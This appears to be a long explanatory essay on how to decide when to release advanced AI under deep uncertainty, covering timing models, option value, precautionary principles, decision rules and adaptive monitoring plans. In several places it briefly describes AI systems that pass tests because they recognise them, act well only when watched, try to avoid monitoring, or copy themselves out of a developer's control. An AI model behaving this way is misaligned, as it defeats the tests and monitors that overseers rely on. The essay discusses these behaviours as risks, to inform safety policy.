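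Testing can make the planner less cautious. In a similar scenario where safety work stays productive for longer, testing shortens the average wait from 6.3 to 4.2 years and raises the average risk at launch from 15.4% to 16.9%. The planner still does better overall because good systems arrive sooner. Testing improves expected value by no more than 3.6% in any of the eight scenarios, partly, according to Bostrom, because he assumed that tests were rare and insensitive.

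The planner should therefore choose a policy that specifies what to do after each test result. An unconditional two-year moratorium would last two years regardless of the results, so it would delay even a system that had passed every test and then allow even one that had failed them all.

### What the option to stop is worth

Test results help only someone who can still change course. Arrow and Fisher (1974) and, independently, Henry (1974) studied irreversible decisions, such as building on a natural site. They showed that when better information is on its way, someone who acts on the average outcome expected today will take irreversible steps too readily, even if they are risk-neutral. That average leaves out option value, the value of keeping the choice open.

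For example, suppose releasing a model now gains 100 with probability 0.9 and loses 800 with probability 0.1. Its expected value is 0.9 × 100 − 0.1 × 800 = 10, so release looks worthwhile. Waiting would cut the gain to 90, but the developer could test the model first and would cancel the release if it failed.

| Share of unsafe systems the test catches | Expected value of waiting | Option value | Compared with releasing now |
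|---|---|---|---|
| All | 0.9 × 90 = 81 | 80 | 71 better |
| Half | 0.9 × 90 − 0.05 × 800 = 41 | 40 | 31 better |
| None | 0.9 × 90 − 0.1 × 800 = 1 | 0 | 9 worse |

Waiting is better than releasing now if the test catches more than about 11% of unsafe systems, so even a poor test can justify a delay when the possible loss is this large. If the test also rejects safe systems, it must catch more of the unsafe ones to justify waiting. A test that caught half the unsafe systems but also rejected 40% of the safe ones would make waiting worth only 8.6.

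The result also depends on how much of the harm the developer could undo. If withdrawing the model quickly would limit the loss to 50, releasing now would be worth 85, more than waiting for a perfect test. Option value is therefore a much stronger reason to delay publishing a model's weights than to delay an online service that the developer can switch off, provided the harm builds up slowly enough for switching off to help.

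### Adopting a technology gradually

Jones's planner set the AI's running time before switching it on, and learned nothing while it ran. In *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, Acemoglu and Lensman (2024) model a society that does learn. Each industry can switch from an old technology to a new one whose productivity grows faster. The new technology may turn out to have disastrous uses. If it does, the damage grows in proportion to its capabilities, and some industries cannot switch back.

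Every year without a disaster makes one less likely. In one example, society starts with a 20% belief that the technology will prove disastrous. If it is, the disaster would take 20 years on average to appear. By Bayes' rule, the belief falls to about 8% after 20 quiet years and 3% after 40. A planner should therefore introduce the technology first in the industries where misuse would do least harm, and speed up adoption once a disaster looks unlikely.

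The example also assumes that half the industries using the technology could not switch back and the damage would be one to five times an industry's output. The old technology grows at 2% a year and the discount rate is 4%. Full adoption should take about 40 years if the new technology grows at 2.6% a year, and almost 60 if it grows at 3.8%.

Surprisingly, a better, faster-growing technology should spread more slowly, partly because it would also do more damage if it went wrong. Faster growth also puts more of the total benefit in the distant future, so a few years' delay gives up a smaller share of it. In industries where the damage would be small compared with what the technology produces, a faster-growing technology should spread more quickly.

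The paper's formula implies that no industry should adopt the new technology for about 18 years at the lower growth rate, or about 9 years at the higher one. These waits are long partly because Acemoglu and Lensman assume the new technology starts out as productive as the old, so there is nothing to gain from it at first. If it started out over 25% more productive, the least dangerous industries should adopt it immediately. The forty-year figure is therefore a poor guide to policy for AI that is already useful, though the case for starting with the safest uses still holds.

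Without regulation, firms adopt AI too early because they bear only part of the damage it causes. Industries may also adopt it in the wrong order, with dangerous uses coming before safer ones. For example, a social media platform could profit from AI-made disinformation even if it were disastrous for democracy. A tax at a single rate would slow adoption in every industry without changing the order. Barring the most dangerous industries from using AI until it has a longer record would change the order, but regulators would have to know roughly which industries those are.

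Acemoglu and Lensman model a disaster as lost output, so their model suits cyberattacks and mass unemployment better than extinction. They also assume that society learns at the same speed however little it uses the technology. They defend this as a simplification, since people can recognise many misuses before a technology is widespread. But they accept that society might learn more from early use, which would favour trying the technology in a few industries first.

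Project Syndicate's *The Right Way to Regulate AI* sets out the economist Joshua Gans's case for learning from small-scale experiments instead of pausing, so that people discover harms while they can still limit the damage. Gans (2024) also wants institutions and infrastructure that make AI adoption easier to reverse. In the release example, easier reversal would lower the loss of 800, which would reduce the value of waiting.

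His proposal works best for harms that show up on a small scale. A trial in ten hospitals could reveal that a model gives bad medical advice, but it would reveal much less about what millions of copies might do together or how a system would behave once people depended on it.

Gans also points to a drawback of regulation that none of the timing models includes. He cites Galasso and Luo (2022), who found that patenting on medical implants fell by 35% after a potential extension of product liability law. Uncertainty about future rules may therefore slow useful work even when a regulator has banned nothing.

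### When delay brings no improvement

Binder and Bostrom both assume rates at which safety improves during a delay, but time alone does not produce that improvement. It also takes researchers, money and access to systems similar enough to the one that matters. In the release example, if a delay brought no test but halved the chance that the model was unsafe, waiting would be worth 45.5. If the delay brought neither a test nor a safer model, waiting would be worth 1. Anyone proposing a pause should therefore be able to say what work it would allow.

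Research may also leave some of the risk in place. If 3 percentage points of the launch risk were permanent, Binder's rule (with D at 10% and L at 0.1%) would favour launching once that risk fell to about 4%, instead of 1%. The state risk may also change. Bostrom cites Aschenbrenner's (2020) argument that humanity is already advanced enough to build doomsday technologies but not yet rich enough to spend heavily on preventing disaster. Faster growth might then improve long-run survival by shortening the dangerous period, even if it raised the near-term risk.

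Tests may not provide useful information either. Bostrom's tests are harder for riskier systems to pass, but a system that could recognise a test might pass at any level of risk. His planner would then become more confident with each pass for no good reason. Repeating similar tests may add little information. A system whose risk stayed at 50% would pass five independent tests only about 3% of the time, but it could pass all five half the time if they shared a blind spot.

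Even a good test helps only if decision-makers act on the result, and Bostrom calls it crucial that they be willing and able to do so. Suppose a test catches half the unsafe systems, but the developer cancels the release after only one in five failed tests because it has promised customers a date or fears a rival. The test then prevents only a tenth of the unsafe releases, and waiting is worth 9, slightly less than releasing immediately without a test.

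Decision-makers can also fail to act on good news. Bostrom compares them to a swimmer who has decided to go in but keeps putting it off because the water is cold. He thinks competition would usually prevent endless delay, and worries more about a single dominant developer or an international body with wide discretion over timing. If each new group in charge is healthy enough to wait another few decades, each may find its own reasons to postpone. In the release example, waiting for even a perfect test would be worth only 8 if a pass led to release just one time in ten.

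## Precaution and other rules for choosing without probabilities

The timing models all start from an estimate of the risk of launching. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (AI as Normal Technology, 2024) that no estimate of the risk of human extinction is reliable enough for a government to act on. If they are right, decision-makers need rules that work without agreed probabilities. Several exist, and they often lead to different decisions.

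### Are the estimates worth using?

Extinction caused by AI is a case of Knight's uncertainty, because nobody has records of similar events. Theory can sometimes make up for missing records, as when scientists extrapolate from thousands of observed small asteroid impacts to large ones. Narayanan and Kapoor see no comparable theory of how technology and politics will develop. Estimates therefore rest on personal judgement, which varies widely. In a months-long tournament that the Forecasting Research Institute ran in late 2022, the median AI expert put the chance of AI causing human extinction by 2100 at 3%, while the median superforecaster put it at 0.38%. The middle half of the AI experts ranged from 0.25% to 12%. Participants could earn money by persuading each other, but few changed their minds.

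Forecasters' past accuracy can't show whose estimates of unlikely dangers to believe. Suppose two forecasters know the true probability of every event, but one of them never gives a figure below 1%. Narayanan and Kapoor calculate that it would take roughly a hundred million forecasts to be 95% sure of seeing the other score better, even with the scoring rule that separates them faster. In practice, then, a forecaster's record wouldn't reveal a habit of overestimating unlikely dangers. Narayanan and Kapoor suspect that many forecasters have this habit, since people who worry about AI are more likely to take up AI safety or forecasting.

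Narayanan and Kapoor also argue that a state should not restrict people's freedom because of controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject, so anyone who wants restrictions must justify the probabilities behind them. Tokson replies that this principle would invalidate much existing law, and that governments already act on climate change and pandemics without precise odds. He cites a survey in which most AI experts put the chance of extinction or something equivalent at 10% or more. That is far above the tournament's 3%, which tends to support Narayanan and Kapoor's view that such estimates are unreliable. But Tokson's main point still holds, because unreliable estimates don't show that the risk is low.

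Doubt about the estimates doesn't usually make the danger negligible either. If the board in the opening case gave equal weight to one in a million and one in twenty, the average would be about 2.5%. For the average to fall below one in 10,000, the board would have to be 99.8% sure that the more optimistic team was right. Narayanan and Kapoor could fairly answer that these weights are guesses too. But they also claim that restricting AI development would probably increase existential risk, and a reader of their essay asked how they could know that if the risk is so hard to estimate.

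Their objection is narrower than the paper's title suggests, because they accept that forecasts may help companies and that governments can use forecasts of AI milestones, where forecasters can build up a record. *A case for nuanced risk assessment*, a reply by a product manager at the forecasting site Metaculus, defends numerical forecasts because they let others track who was right. That is a good reason to publish forecasts of AI progress, but a correct forecast of extinction could not be scored because no one would be alive to do it.

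### Three options and two states

Suppose the board's model is either safe or unsafe, and the board can release it generally, restrict it to chosen users, or halt. The payoffs below are invented and measure the value of each result to everyone affected. Regret is the difference between a result's payoff and the best payoff available in the same state.

| Option | Payoff if safe | Payoff if unsafe | Regret if safe | Regret if unsafe |
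|---|---|---|---|---|
| General release | 100 | −1,000 | 0 | 1,000 |
| Restricted release | 60 | −80 | 40 | 80 |
| Halt | 0 | 0 | 100 | 0 |

Maximin means choosing the option whose worst outcome is least bad. The worst outcomes are −1,000, −80 and 0, so the board halts. Minimax regret means choosing the option with the smallest maximum regret. The maximum regrets are 1,000, 80 and 100, so the board restricts the release.

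Calculating expected value requires a probability. If p is the chance that the model is unsafe, general release has an expected value of 100 − 1,100p, restricted release 60 − 140p, and a halt 0. General release is best when p is below 4.2%, restricted release is best between 4.2% and about 43%, and a halt is best above that.

Maximin considers only the worst outcomes, so the board would still halt if a safe general release were worth a million, or if an unsafe restricted release caused a loss of only 1. Economists have called this infinite risk aversion. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein, in *‘We simply do not know’*, answers that the charge makes sense only if people know the odds they are refusing. That is a good defence for someone who knows nothing about the probabilities, but the board has some information about them from its 100 test results.

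Minimax regret takes account of lost benefits, but it has the odd flaw that removing an option the board would not choose can change what the board should do. Suppose a new law bans general release. The best result with a safe model is now 60, so the halt's maximum regret falls from 100 to 60, while restricted release still has a maximum regret of 80. Under this rule, the board should now halt instead of choosing restricted release.

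Another approach is to treat every state as equally likely. If "safe" and "unsafe" each have a 50% chance, the halt narrowly beats restricted release, which is worth −10. But if the board divides "safe" into "safe and popular" and "safe and unpopular", with the same payoffs, the chance of "unsafe" drops to a third and restricted release becomes the better choice, with a value of 13. Sunstein calls the equal-likelihood assumption essentially arbitrary, and in this example the choice depends on how the board divides the states.

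### When the probability is a range

People who can't defend a single probability can often defend a range, which decision theorists call an imprecise probability. Suppose the board knows only that the chance of "unsafe" lies between 1% and 50%. At 1%, general release is worth 89, restricted release 58.6 and a halt 0. At 50%, the values are −450, −10 and 0. Each option is best somewhere in the range.

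More evidence would settle the choice only if one option were best across the whole range that remained. A range of 5% to 40% is still very wide, but it would be enough because restricted release is best throughout it. Sunstein recommends similar reasoning, called break-even analysis, when uncertainty has limits. If a cybersecurity rule costs $100 million and its benefits are between $150 million and $5 billion, regulators can adopt it without knowing the exact figure.

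If the range crosses one of these points, the rules again lead to different choices. The board would choose the halt if it compared the lowest expected value each option might have. It would choose restricted release if it compared how far each option's expected value might fall short of the best option's, because the largest shortfall is about 30 for restricted release, 89 for the halt and 450 for general release.

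With these payoffs, the dispute over the board's original estimates matters little, because general release is best if the chance of "unsafe" is one in a million and only 8 points worse than restricted release if it is one in twenty. The dispute would matter far more if an unsafe general release lost a million points instead of a thousand. General release would then be best only if the chance of "unsafe" was below about one in 25,000.

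*Weighing the Risks of Climate Change* (Buchak, 2019) offers a compromise between maximin and expected value, arguing that people can reasonably give worse outcomes more weight than their probabilities alone would. In one of Buchak's examples, a person weights the better outcome by the square of its probability and gives the remaining weight to the worse one. With that weighting, general release is best only below a 2.1% chance of "unsafe", and the halt is best above about 24%. The board becomes more cautious, but a large enough benefit could still change its decision.

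Buchak thinks policymakers who don't know how cautious the affected people are should assume the greatest caution that is still reasonable. Her method still requires probabilities, so it is more useful to the board for deciding how cautious to be about a risk whose probability it knows than about one whose probability it doesn't. *Philosophical foundations for worst-case arguments* (2023) distinguishes giving extra weight to bad outcomes from disliking unknown odds, and argues that the first is a better basis for precaution.

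### A rival who releases anyway

The halt has a value of 0 only if nobody else releases a similar model. Suppose a rival will release one whatever the board does, the two models share any dangerous flaw, and a second disaster would add no damage to the first. Every option then leads to 100 if the models are safe and −1,000 if they are unsafe. The halt no longer guarantees at least 0, so maximin gives the board no reason to choose it.

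Now suppose halting would have a 30% chance of persuading the rival to stop too. Maximin does not reflect this reduction in the chance of disaster, because the worst outcome is still −1,000. Expected value does reflect it, so if the chance of "unsafe" is 20%, releasing is worth −120 and halting is worth −84. A halt that bound both companies would restore the guaranteed 0, but would require an agreement or a law.

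### The precautionary principle

Governments often express caution about uncertain dangers through a precautionary principle. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Precautionary Principles* compares two of the best known of its many versions. The fairly weak version in the 1992 Rio Declaration bars states from citing a lack of full scientific certainty as a reason to postpone cost-effective measures against threats of serious or irreversible environmental damage. The stronger version in the 1998 Wingspread Statement calls for precautions when an activity threatens health or the environment, even if science has not fully established cause and effect, and places the burden of proof on whoever proposes the activity.

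According to Buchak, uncertainty is no excuse for failing to take precautions under the weak principle, while under the strong one it is a reason to take them. The board could not, under the weak principle, dismiss its four failed tests just because nobody had proved that they mattered. Under the strong principle, it would have to act on them until the developer showed that the model was safe enough.

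Critics say the weak principle is trivial because no reasonable person demands complete certainty. But opponents of regulation have often demanded it, and the encyclopedia cites the link between asbestos and lung disease as a case where proof came too late to prevent severe damage. In *Philosophy and the Precautionary Principle*, the philosopher Daniel Steel also uses the weak principle as a test of decision methods, one that counts against any method that scientific uncertainty can paralyse. A regulator's rule of doing nothing about AI until experts agreed on a probability would fail this test.

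Who bears the burden of proof also affects what people find out. A developer has a reason to test its model thoroughly if it must show that the model is safe, but it may prefer not to look for problems if the model counts as safe until someone proves otherwise. Narayanan and Kapoor put the burden on those who want restrictions. This keeps speculative fears from limiting freedom, but for frontier models it requires outsiders to produce evidence that the developer is best placed to gather.

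### Gardiner's conditions

The philosopher Stephen Gardiner tried in 2006 to identify when strong precaution makes sense. He imagined a choice between option A, which brings either $100 or a bullet, and option B, which brings either $50 or a slap on the wrist. Someone who knows nothing about the odds should surely choose B, as maximin requires. Drawing on the political philosopher John Rawls, Gardiner proposed using maximin when four conditions hold:

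1. Decision-makers cannot know the probabilities, or know them only very insecurely.
2. They care relatively little about gains above the minimum that maximin guarantees.
3. The options that maximin rejects have unacceptable outcomes.
4. The outcomes under consideration are realistic.

Advanced AI largely meets the first condition. The tournament's estimates of the probability of extinction run from well under 1% to more than 10%. That range sets rough limits, but they are too far apart to help much in choosing what to do. Many smaller harms don't meet the condition, because trials can measure them.

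The second condition is the hardest to meet because many people care a great deal about what AI might bring, especially if it could prevent some of the 170,000 deaths that Bostrom says occur each day. Sunstein warns that eliminating AI's worst cases would also sacrifice extraordinary gains in health, safety and money. A delay of a few months would give up much less than a permanent halt, and some measures may give up almost nothing. Winter and Bullock (2026) argue in *Radical Optionality* that governments have a class of policies that would improve safety without significantly slowing innovation.

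According to the encyclopedia, the economist Jonathan Aldred reads this condition differently, as meaning that some outcomes are so bad that no gain could outweigh them. Someone who felt that way about extinction could care deeply about new cures and still use maximin. But they would have to give up even the most valuable cure to avoid any credible chance of extinction, however small.

Extinction satisfies the condition about unacceptable outcomes. However, the precaution must also guarantee something acceptable, and one company's halt guarantees very little while its rivals continue. Steigleder, Graf Keyserlingk and Richter (2024), in *The Argument from Catastrophe in Climate Change*, make a similar point about climate policy. Rawls imagined a single chooser, or many in identical positions, deciding between two clearly defined societies, whereas real countries act separately. If one country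 cuts its emissions, polluting industries may move abroad. AI developers face the same difficulty if their customers can switch to a competitor.

Because outcomes must be realistic, people don't have to guard against what Hopster calls "any dreamed-up catastrophe". A danger can count as realistic without a known probability if scientific arguments, such as precedent and analogy, support it. Tokson's examples of systems that learned to do the wrong thing give loss of control some precedent. Detailed accounts of how extinction would follow have much less support. In one scenario from the tournament, for example, an AI lowers the Earth's temperature to make computers run faster and accidentally wipes out humanity.

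Gardiner's conditions therefore support a short delay, or a restriction that binds all the leading developers, much more strongly than a permanent halt by one of them. Steel objects that the conditions make the choice so easy that other rules usually agree with maximin. The payoff table supports his objection. If a safe general release were worth 5 instead of 100 and a safe restricted release were worth 3, minimax regret would also favour the halt, and so would expected value at any risk above 3.6%. The rules disagree when the gains are large, and Gardiner's conditions do not help to choose between them in those cases.

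### Can precaution forbid everything?

Sunstein (2003), in *Beyond the Precautionary Principle*, rejects the strong precautionary principle because it "leads in no direction at all". Every choice, including doing nothing, creates some risk. Releasing an AI model might help an attacker, restricting it might leave a hospital without a useful diagnostic tool, and halting development might delay a cure. A principle that forbids anything risky therefore forbids all three. In *Paralyzing Principle*, Sunstein accepts that paying to avoid a small chance of complete disaster can be worthwhile, as with buying insurance, but he denies that this justifies the principle, since the precautions carry risks too.

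Defenders reply that most precautionary principles apply only to serious harms, and that the risks of acting and not acting are rarely equal. This reply is weaker for AI than for most technologies, because opponents of a halt also warn of enormous losses, such as decades of preventable deaths or a reckless rival taking the lead. Requiring a minimum amount of evidence doesn't solve the problem either because, as Steel points out, the harms on both sides may meet that standard.

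Steel's own solution is to make the precaution proportionate to the threat, and he defines proportionality by two requirements. Consistency requires that the version of the principle used to justify a precaution not also count against it. Efficiency requires choosing the least costly precaution that passes this test. He illustrates consistency with the 2003 invasion of Iraq. If every version of the principle that supported a pre-emptive war would also have counted against it, precaution could not justify the war.

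A rule requiring the board to ban anything that might cause irreversible harm would fail the consistency test. It would ban release, but it would also ban the halt, because people could die waiting for a delayed cure. A better rule would restrict a model when there is scientific evidence that it could cause a catastrophe. The four unexplained failures might count as such evidence, and it is hard to think of comparable evidence that restricting one model would cause a catastrophe. If a halt also passed the test, efficiency would favour restricted release because it would sacrifice less, provided it gave enough protection.

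This answers the objection that precaution must forbid everything, but people can still disagree about what counts as evidence. Someone who thinks a halt would give a dangerous rival the lead could demand that the board treat that risk as seriously as the failed tests. Steel's method would at least make both sides apply the same standard.

Sunstein supports precaution in some cases. *The Catastrophic Harm Precautionary Principle* (2006) favors guarding against worst cases when catastrophe is possible, partly because politicians delay when the costs come now and the benefits come much later. For harms that are irreversible but poorly understood, Sunstein's *Irreversible and Catastrophic* uses the idea of option value to recommend paying for an option to prevent them later. He later asked, about any use of maximin, how much worse the worst case is than the other bad outcomes and what people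 would lose by avoiding it.

In the payoff table, moving from general to restricted release gives up 40 if the model is safe and reduces the loss by 920 if it is unsafe. Moving from restricted release to a halt gives up 60 if the model is safe and avoids a loss of 80 if it is unsafe. The first precaution is much easier to justify than the second, even without a probability. Sunstein also warns that a society that paid to eliminate every possible catastrophe could have nothing left for a very bad hazard with a 90% chance of happening. But he thinks strong protection is reasonable when the odds of a genuine catastrophe are unknown and waiting to learn more would be imprudent.

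### Tiny probabilities of vast harm

Expected value has its own difficulty with catastrophes, because a large enough loss can dominate the calculation however small its probability. Narayanan and Kapoor compare some arguments about AI to Pascal's wager, the argument that even a minute chance of an infinite reward makes it rational to believe in God. The million-year future described earlier contained 8,000 trillion years of life. A one-in-a-billion chance of losing it would be an expected loss of 8 million life-years, equal to 100,000 lives of 80 years each. Assuming a longer future would increase that figure without limit.

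An argument that rests on a tiny chance of catastrophe can support almost any policy. If there is a one-in-a-billion chance that an unsafe model destroys humanity, there may be a similar chance that a halt prevents humanity from developing the technology to stop an asteroid. The decision then depends on comparing guesses about two tiny probabilities. A rule that excludes any option with some chance of catastrophe would probably exclude every option.

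Another rule is to ignore all probabilities below a fixed level, but that level has to apply to the total risk from a series of decisions. If regulators applied a limit of one in a million to each release separately, 10,000 releases just under it could together carry a risk of almost 1%.

Current estimates for AI are not of this kind. The superforecasters' median of 0.38% is about one in 260. Among 8 billion people, that is about 30 million expected deaths, not counting future generations. Narayanan and Kapoor think this figure could be a vast overestimate, and if the true risk were one in a billion, only 8 deaths would be expected. But treating the danger as negligible requires great confidence that the higher estimates are wrong. Someone who gave just 1% weight to the AI experts' median of 3%, and assumed no risk otherwise, would still expect 2.4 million deaths.

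These estimates cover every way AI might cause extinction by 2100, and a single decision would change only part of that risk. Restricting one model would save about 3,000 lives in expectation if it removed a ten-thousandth of a 0.38% risk. That could justify a cheap restriction but perhaps not a very expensive one. A rule for the whole industry might remove a much larger share, though nobody has a good estimate of how much. Another reader of Narayanan and Kapoor's essay pointed out that a general probability of doom doesn't show what difference a policy would make. It is unclear even what AI development without safety work would look like, since companies make their systems more controllable partly to sell them.

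## Planning for many futures: robust and adaptive methods

The decision rules described so far are ways to choose from a fixed list of options. Planners can also improve the options by finding where a plan would fail and changing it. They aim for a robust strategy, one that does acceptably well across many plausible futures, though it may not be the best in any of them.

### Testing a plan until it fails

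Robust decision making is a method developed at RAND. Most analysts begin with a best forecast and then look for the plan that suits it. Lempert, Popper and colleagues (2013), in *Making Good Decisions Without Predictions*, instead begin with a plan and look for the assumptions under which it would fail. People who disagree about the forecast can still take part in that search. The method has four steps, which analysts repeat until the decision-makers settle on a strategy:

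1. The people involved define their goals, the available actions and the uncertainties.
2. Analysts run each plan through a computer model hundreds or thousands of times, changing the assumptions each time.
3. They search the results for the conditions that separate failures from successes.
4. They compare how much protection each possible revision gives with what it would cost, and decide whether to adopt it.

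In 2007 RAND used this method to help the Inland Empire Utilities Agency, a water supplier in Southern California. The agency's 2005 plan relied on a 75% increase in groundwater use and a 600% increase in recycled water, and did not consider climate change. RAND tested the plan in 200 cases running to 2030, with different assumptions about the climate, the price of imported water and how well the agency would meet its targets. The agency counted a case as a failure if total costs, including the cost of shortages, were at least 20% above the original estimate, and the plan failed in about 120 cases.

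The high costs arose when three things happened together: rainfall fell by at least 10%, rain reaching the aquifers fell by at least 3%, and climate change affected imports more than expected. RAND then tested a version with the same early investments, in which the agency would check every five years whether the gap between projected supply and demand had grown too large, and act if it had. This version failed in only about 30 cases. The agency adopted this version and added more early work on recycling and on storing water from wet years, which cut the failures to 25. Other early improvements would have prevented almost all the failures but would have been harder to carry out.

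A plan's failure in 25 of 200 cases does not mean it has a 12.5% chance of failing, because nobody knows how likely each case is. If RAND had added a hundred very dry futures, the number of failures would probably have risen without any change in California's prospects. The list of conditions is therefore more useful than the count. Managers can watch for them, and even someone who doubts that the climate is changing can see what the extra spending would protect against.

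The method can also show that a dispute depends on a single assumption. In 2007 Congress was debating whether to renew a federal guarantee that covered insurers against very large terrorist attacks. The Congressional Budget Office and the Treasury concluded that renewal would cost taxpayers money, but they had assumed that a future Congress would give uninsured property owners nothing after an attack. RAND varied 17 factors over thousands of runs, without having to predict what Congress would do. The two factors that mattered most were the chance of an attack causing more than $40 billion in losses and the share of uninsured losses that Congress would cover. Lempert and colleagues point out that assuming almost any share other than zero would have changed the two agencies' conclusion.

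### Signposts and triggers

The water agency's five-yearly check is a simple form of adaptive planning. In 2013 Marjolijn Haasnoot, Jan Kwakkel and colleagues described a fuller version, called dynamic adaptive policy pathways. Planners work out when each action would stop being good enough, which actions could replace it, and which early choices would rule out later ones. They then choose signposts to monitor and set a trigger point for each, the reading at which they will take a prepared next step. The Thames Estuary 2100 plan for London's flood defences follows this approach, so planners can bring major works forward or postpone them depending on how fast the sea rises.

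A trigger has to come early enough for the next step to work. Suppose criminals are using an AI model for fraud, the number of daily cases doubles every day, and the developer wants no more than 1,280 cases a day. If the developer needs two days to restrict access, it must start by the time there are 320 cases a day. If it needs a week, it must start by the time there are 10, and so few cases could be hard to distinguish from ordinary fraud.

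Very sensitive triggers also produce false alarms. A signpost that gives a false alarm in 5% of weeks has a 74% chance of giving at least one in six months. Waiting for two alarms in a row would reduce that chance to about 6%, but it would delay the response by a week. With cases doubling daily, they would multiply by 128 in that week.

### A pathway for a restricted release

The board in the opening case could apply this method to its model, which went beyond its instructions in four of 100 safety tests. Suppose it first gives 50 organisations access and adopts the following plan. The numbers are invented.

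| Signpost | Trigger | Prepared step |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks in which the model goes beyond its instructions | None in 30,000 tasks checked by reviewers, and engineers have explained the four failed tests | Widen access to 500 organisations |
| Tasks in which the model goes beyond its instructions | Two in one week | Narrow access to tasks in which a person approves every action |
| Outside testers' attempts to obtain help with a serious cyberattack | One success | Suspend the relevant functions for all but a few vetted users |
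| Attempts by the model to avoid monitoring | One confirmed attempt | Withdraw the model the same day |
| Release of a similar model's weights by a rival | Publication | Review the whole plan, because restricting access may now prevent less misuse |

If reviewers check 2,500 tasks a week, they will need 12 weeks to check 30,000, so access cannot widen for at least that long. A model that goes beyond its instructions once in 10,000 tasks would have only a 5% chance of completing 30,000 tasks without doing so. One that does so once in 100,000 tasks would have a 74% chance, so the trigger would delay some fairly safe models. The plan also works only while the developer keeps the weights private.

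An adaptive plan can be worse than a fixed one if its signposts are poor. In the earlier payoff table, permanently restricted release was worth 60 if the model was safe and −80 if it was unsafe. Suppose the adaptive plan is worth 90 if the model is safe, because more people eventually use it. If the model is unsafe, the plan is worth −20 when the signposts reveal the danger in time and −1,000 when they don't and access widens.

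| Chance that the model is unsafe | Share of unsafe models the signposts must catch for the adaptive plan to be better |
|---|---|
| 5% | 36% |
| 10% | 66% |
| 20% | 82% |
| 50% | 91% |

If monitoring misses a warning, a permanently restricted model still has only 50 users, but the adaptive plan could lead to a general release. The board should therefore be much more confident in its monitoring before promising to widen access than before promising to narrow it.

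### Rehearsals and shared plans for AI

So far, most work applying these ideas to AI has produced exercises and proposals. RAND's *America Should Assume the Worst About AI* (2025) urges national security leaders, whether optimistic or pessimistic about the technology, to be ready to adapt their strategies. Girven describes the Infinite Potential simulations, which let officials and others rehearse their response to an AI crisis. The exercises show where experts agree, where their intuitions differ and how the quality of their decisions changes as events speed up. These findings can expose weak assumptions, but a few groups' choices in a simulation don't show how a policy would perform across hundreds of futures.

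*The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies* (Mengesha, 2026) recommends robust decision making for AI but does not run a model. Mengesha mainly criticizes developers for planning in detail how to prevent harm but planning far less for a joint response when prevention fails. For example, a model might copy itself out of a company's control but fail to improve itself, leaving everyone unsure how dangerous it was. The developer, cloud providers and government agencies might then discuss their responses for the first time during the crisis.

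To prevent this, Mengesha proposes a Scenario Response Registry. An independent panel would choose scenarios, and developers, cloud providers, infrastructure operators and agencies would file plans stating what would make them act, what they would do and what resources they would commit. A public authority would look for gaps and conflicts between the plans. Companies with good plans might get easier access to public computing power or government contracts, and those that failed to act as promised might forfeit a bond. A basic version would need only a set of scenarios, willing participants, a reviewing body and regular exercises.

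Part of the case for the registry comes from experiments in which players contribute money to prevent a climate catastrophe. When they do not know where the danger threshold lies, cooperation collapses, even among players who want it to succeed. Mengesha argues that AI companies face a similar problem and that seeing each other's plans would help. However, the registry would reduce only their uncertainty about what other companies will do, not their uncertainty about how capable a model must be before it becomes dangerous.

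Mengesha also recognises that companies might file plans they cannot or do not intend to carry out, and that a full registry could create false confidence. Mengesha answers critics by arguing that an imperfect system now is better than a perfect one later, especially when institutions need practice. This argument is persuasive if the exercises test whether companies can do what they promised. Without such tests, the filed plans could give officials a reason to prepare less.

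### Putting numbers on imagined disasters

Analysts can test a plan only against futures they have thought of. In *Dark Speculation*, Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues (2025) propose a process for identifying more of them. An agency writes a detailed account of a possible AI catastrophe. A separate group of underwriters, the insurance specialists who price risks, then estimates how likely the catastrophe is and how much damage it would do. The agency combines these figures with estimates for disasters that have already happened, publishes the result and writes another scenario.

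The process has a precedent in the US terrorism-insurance programme, which asks insurers to estimate their losses from precisely described hypothetical attacks. The programme asks mainly about losses, so it is a better precedent for estimating damage than probability.

The basic calculation multiplies each disaster's expected yearly frequency by its average loss and adds up the results. Here it is with three invented scenarios:

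| Imagined disaster | Expected frequency | Loss each time | Expected loss per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Regional power failure | Once in 50 years | $10 billion | $0.2 billion |
| Collapse of a payment system | Once in 200 years | $100 billion | $0.5 billion |
| Worldwide infrastructure failure | Once in 1,000 years | $1 trillion | $1 billion |

The total expected loss is $1.7 billion a year. Carpenter and colleagues compare this kind of estimate with that of an analyst who does not speculate systematically and so notices each imagined risk only with probability π. On average, the analyst's estimate is too low by (1 − π) times the expected loss. If π is 30%, the analyst's estimate averages about $0.5 billion, which is $1.2 billion too low.

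This result is limited because the proof measures the analyst's error against the underwriters' estimate, not the true risk. If the underwriters estimated that the worldwide failure would happen once in 100 years, the total would rise to $10.7 billion. Nobody could check which figure was right, and the analyst who had ignored the scenario might be closer to the truth. The process makes disagreements about probability easier to see but does not resolve them.

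Carpenter and colleagues consider the danger of alarmism. Keeping the writers and underwriters separate should help, provided the underwriters become more sceptical as the stories become more extreme. If they share the writers' fears, their estimates could lead to an unjustified ban. Carpenter and colleagues therefore warn regulators not to impose the strictest possible rule merely because someone can imagine a world-ending catastrophe.

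Other limits are harder to fix. The basic model treats disasters as independent, but a failed power grid could also bring down transport and financial markets. A misaligned AI system might also choose an attack that people had not prepared for. Keeping some scenarios secret could help prevent that, but would also limit what companies and governments learn from each other. The paper provides a procedure and mathematical proofs, but no estimates of actual losses from AI. Even without reliable probabilities, planners could use its scenarios to test whether a restricted release or a shutdown plan would work.

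### Can these methods work for AI?

Robust decision making needs a model of the system, and AI policy is much harder to model than a water supply. Analysts could simulate developers, regulators and users as separate agents that respond to each other. But they would have to specify how rivals react to a pause and how quickly AI could speed up its own development, and experts disagree about both.

Lempert and colleagues would reply that a model can be useful without making accurate predictions, because its purpose is to show what follows from each set of assumptions. In *Decision Making under Deep Uncertainty and the Great Acceleration*, Lempert (2025) also favours using several kinds of model and developing solutions with the people involved, which he thinks could repair the conversation between experts, decision-makers and the public. These replies are good when people disagree about the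 size or speed of a known effect, but weaker when every model leaves out the same danger, because a plan could then succeed in all 1,000 simulated futures and still fail in the real one.

Signposts could give false reassurance if an AI system behaves well only when people are watching. Measures of harm in the outside world, such as banks' fraud losses, would be harder for the system to manipulate. Mengesha wants developers to use more of these measures, but they usually reveal a problem only after someone has suffered. Monitoring also requires continuous spending and skilled staff, and companies may resist clear triggers that limit their freedom to compete.

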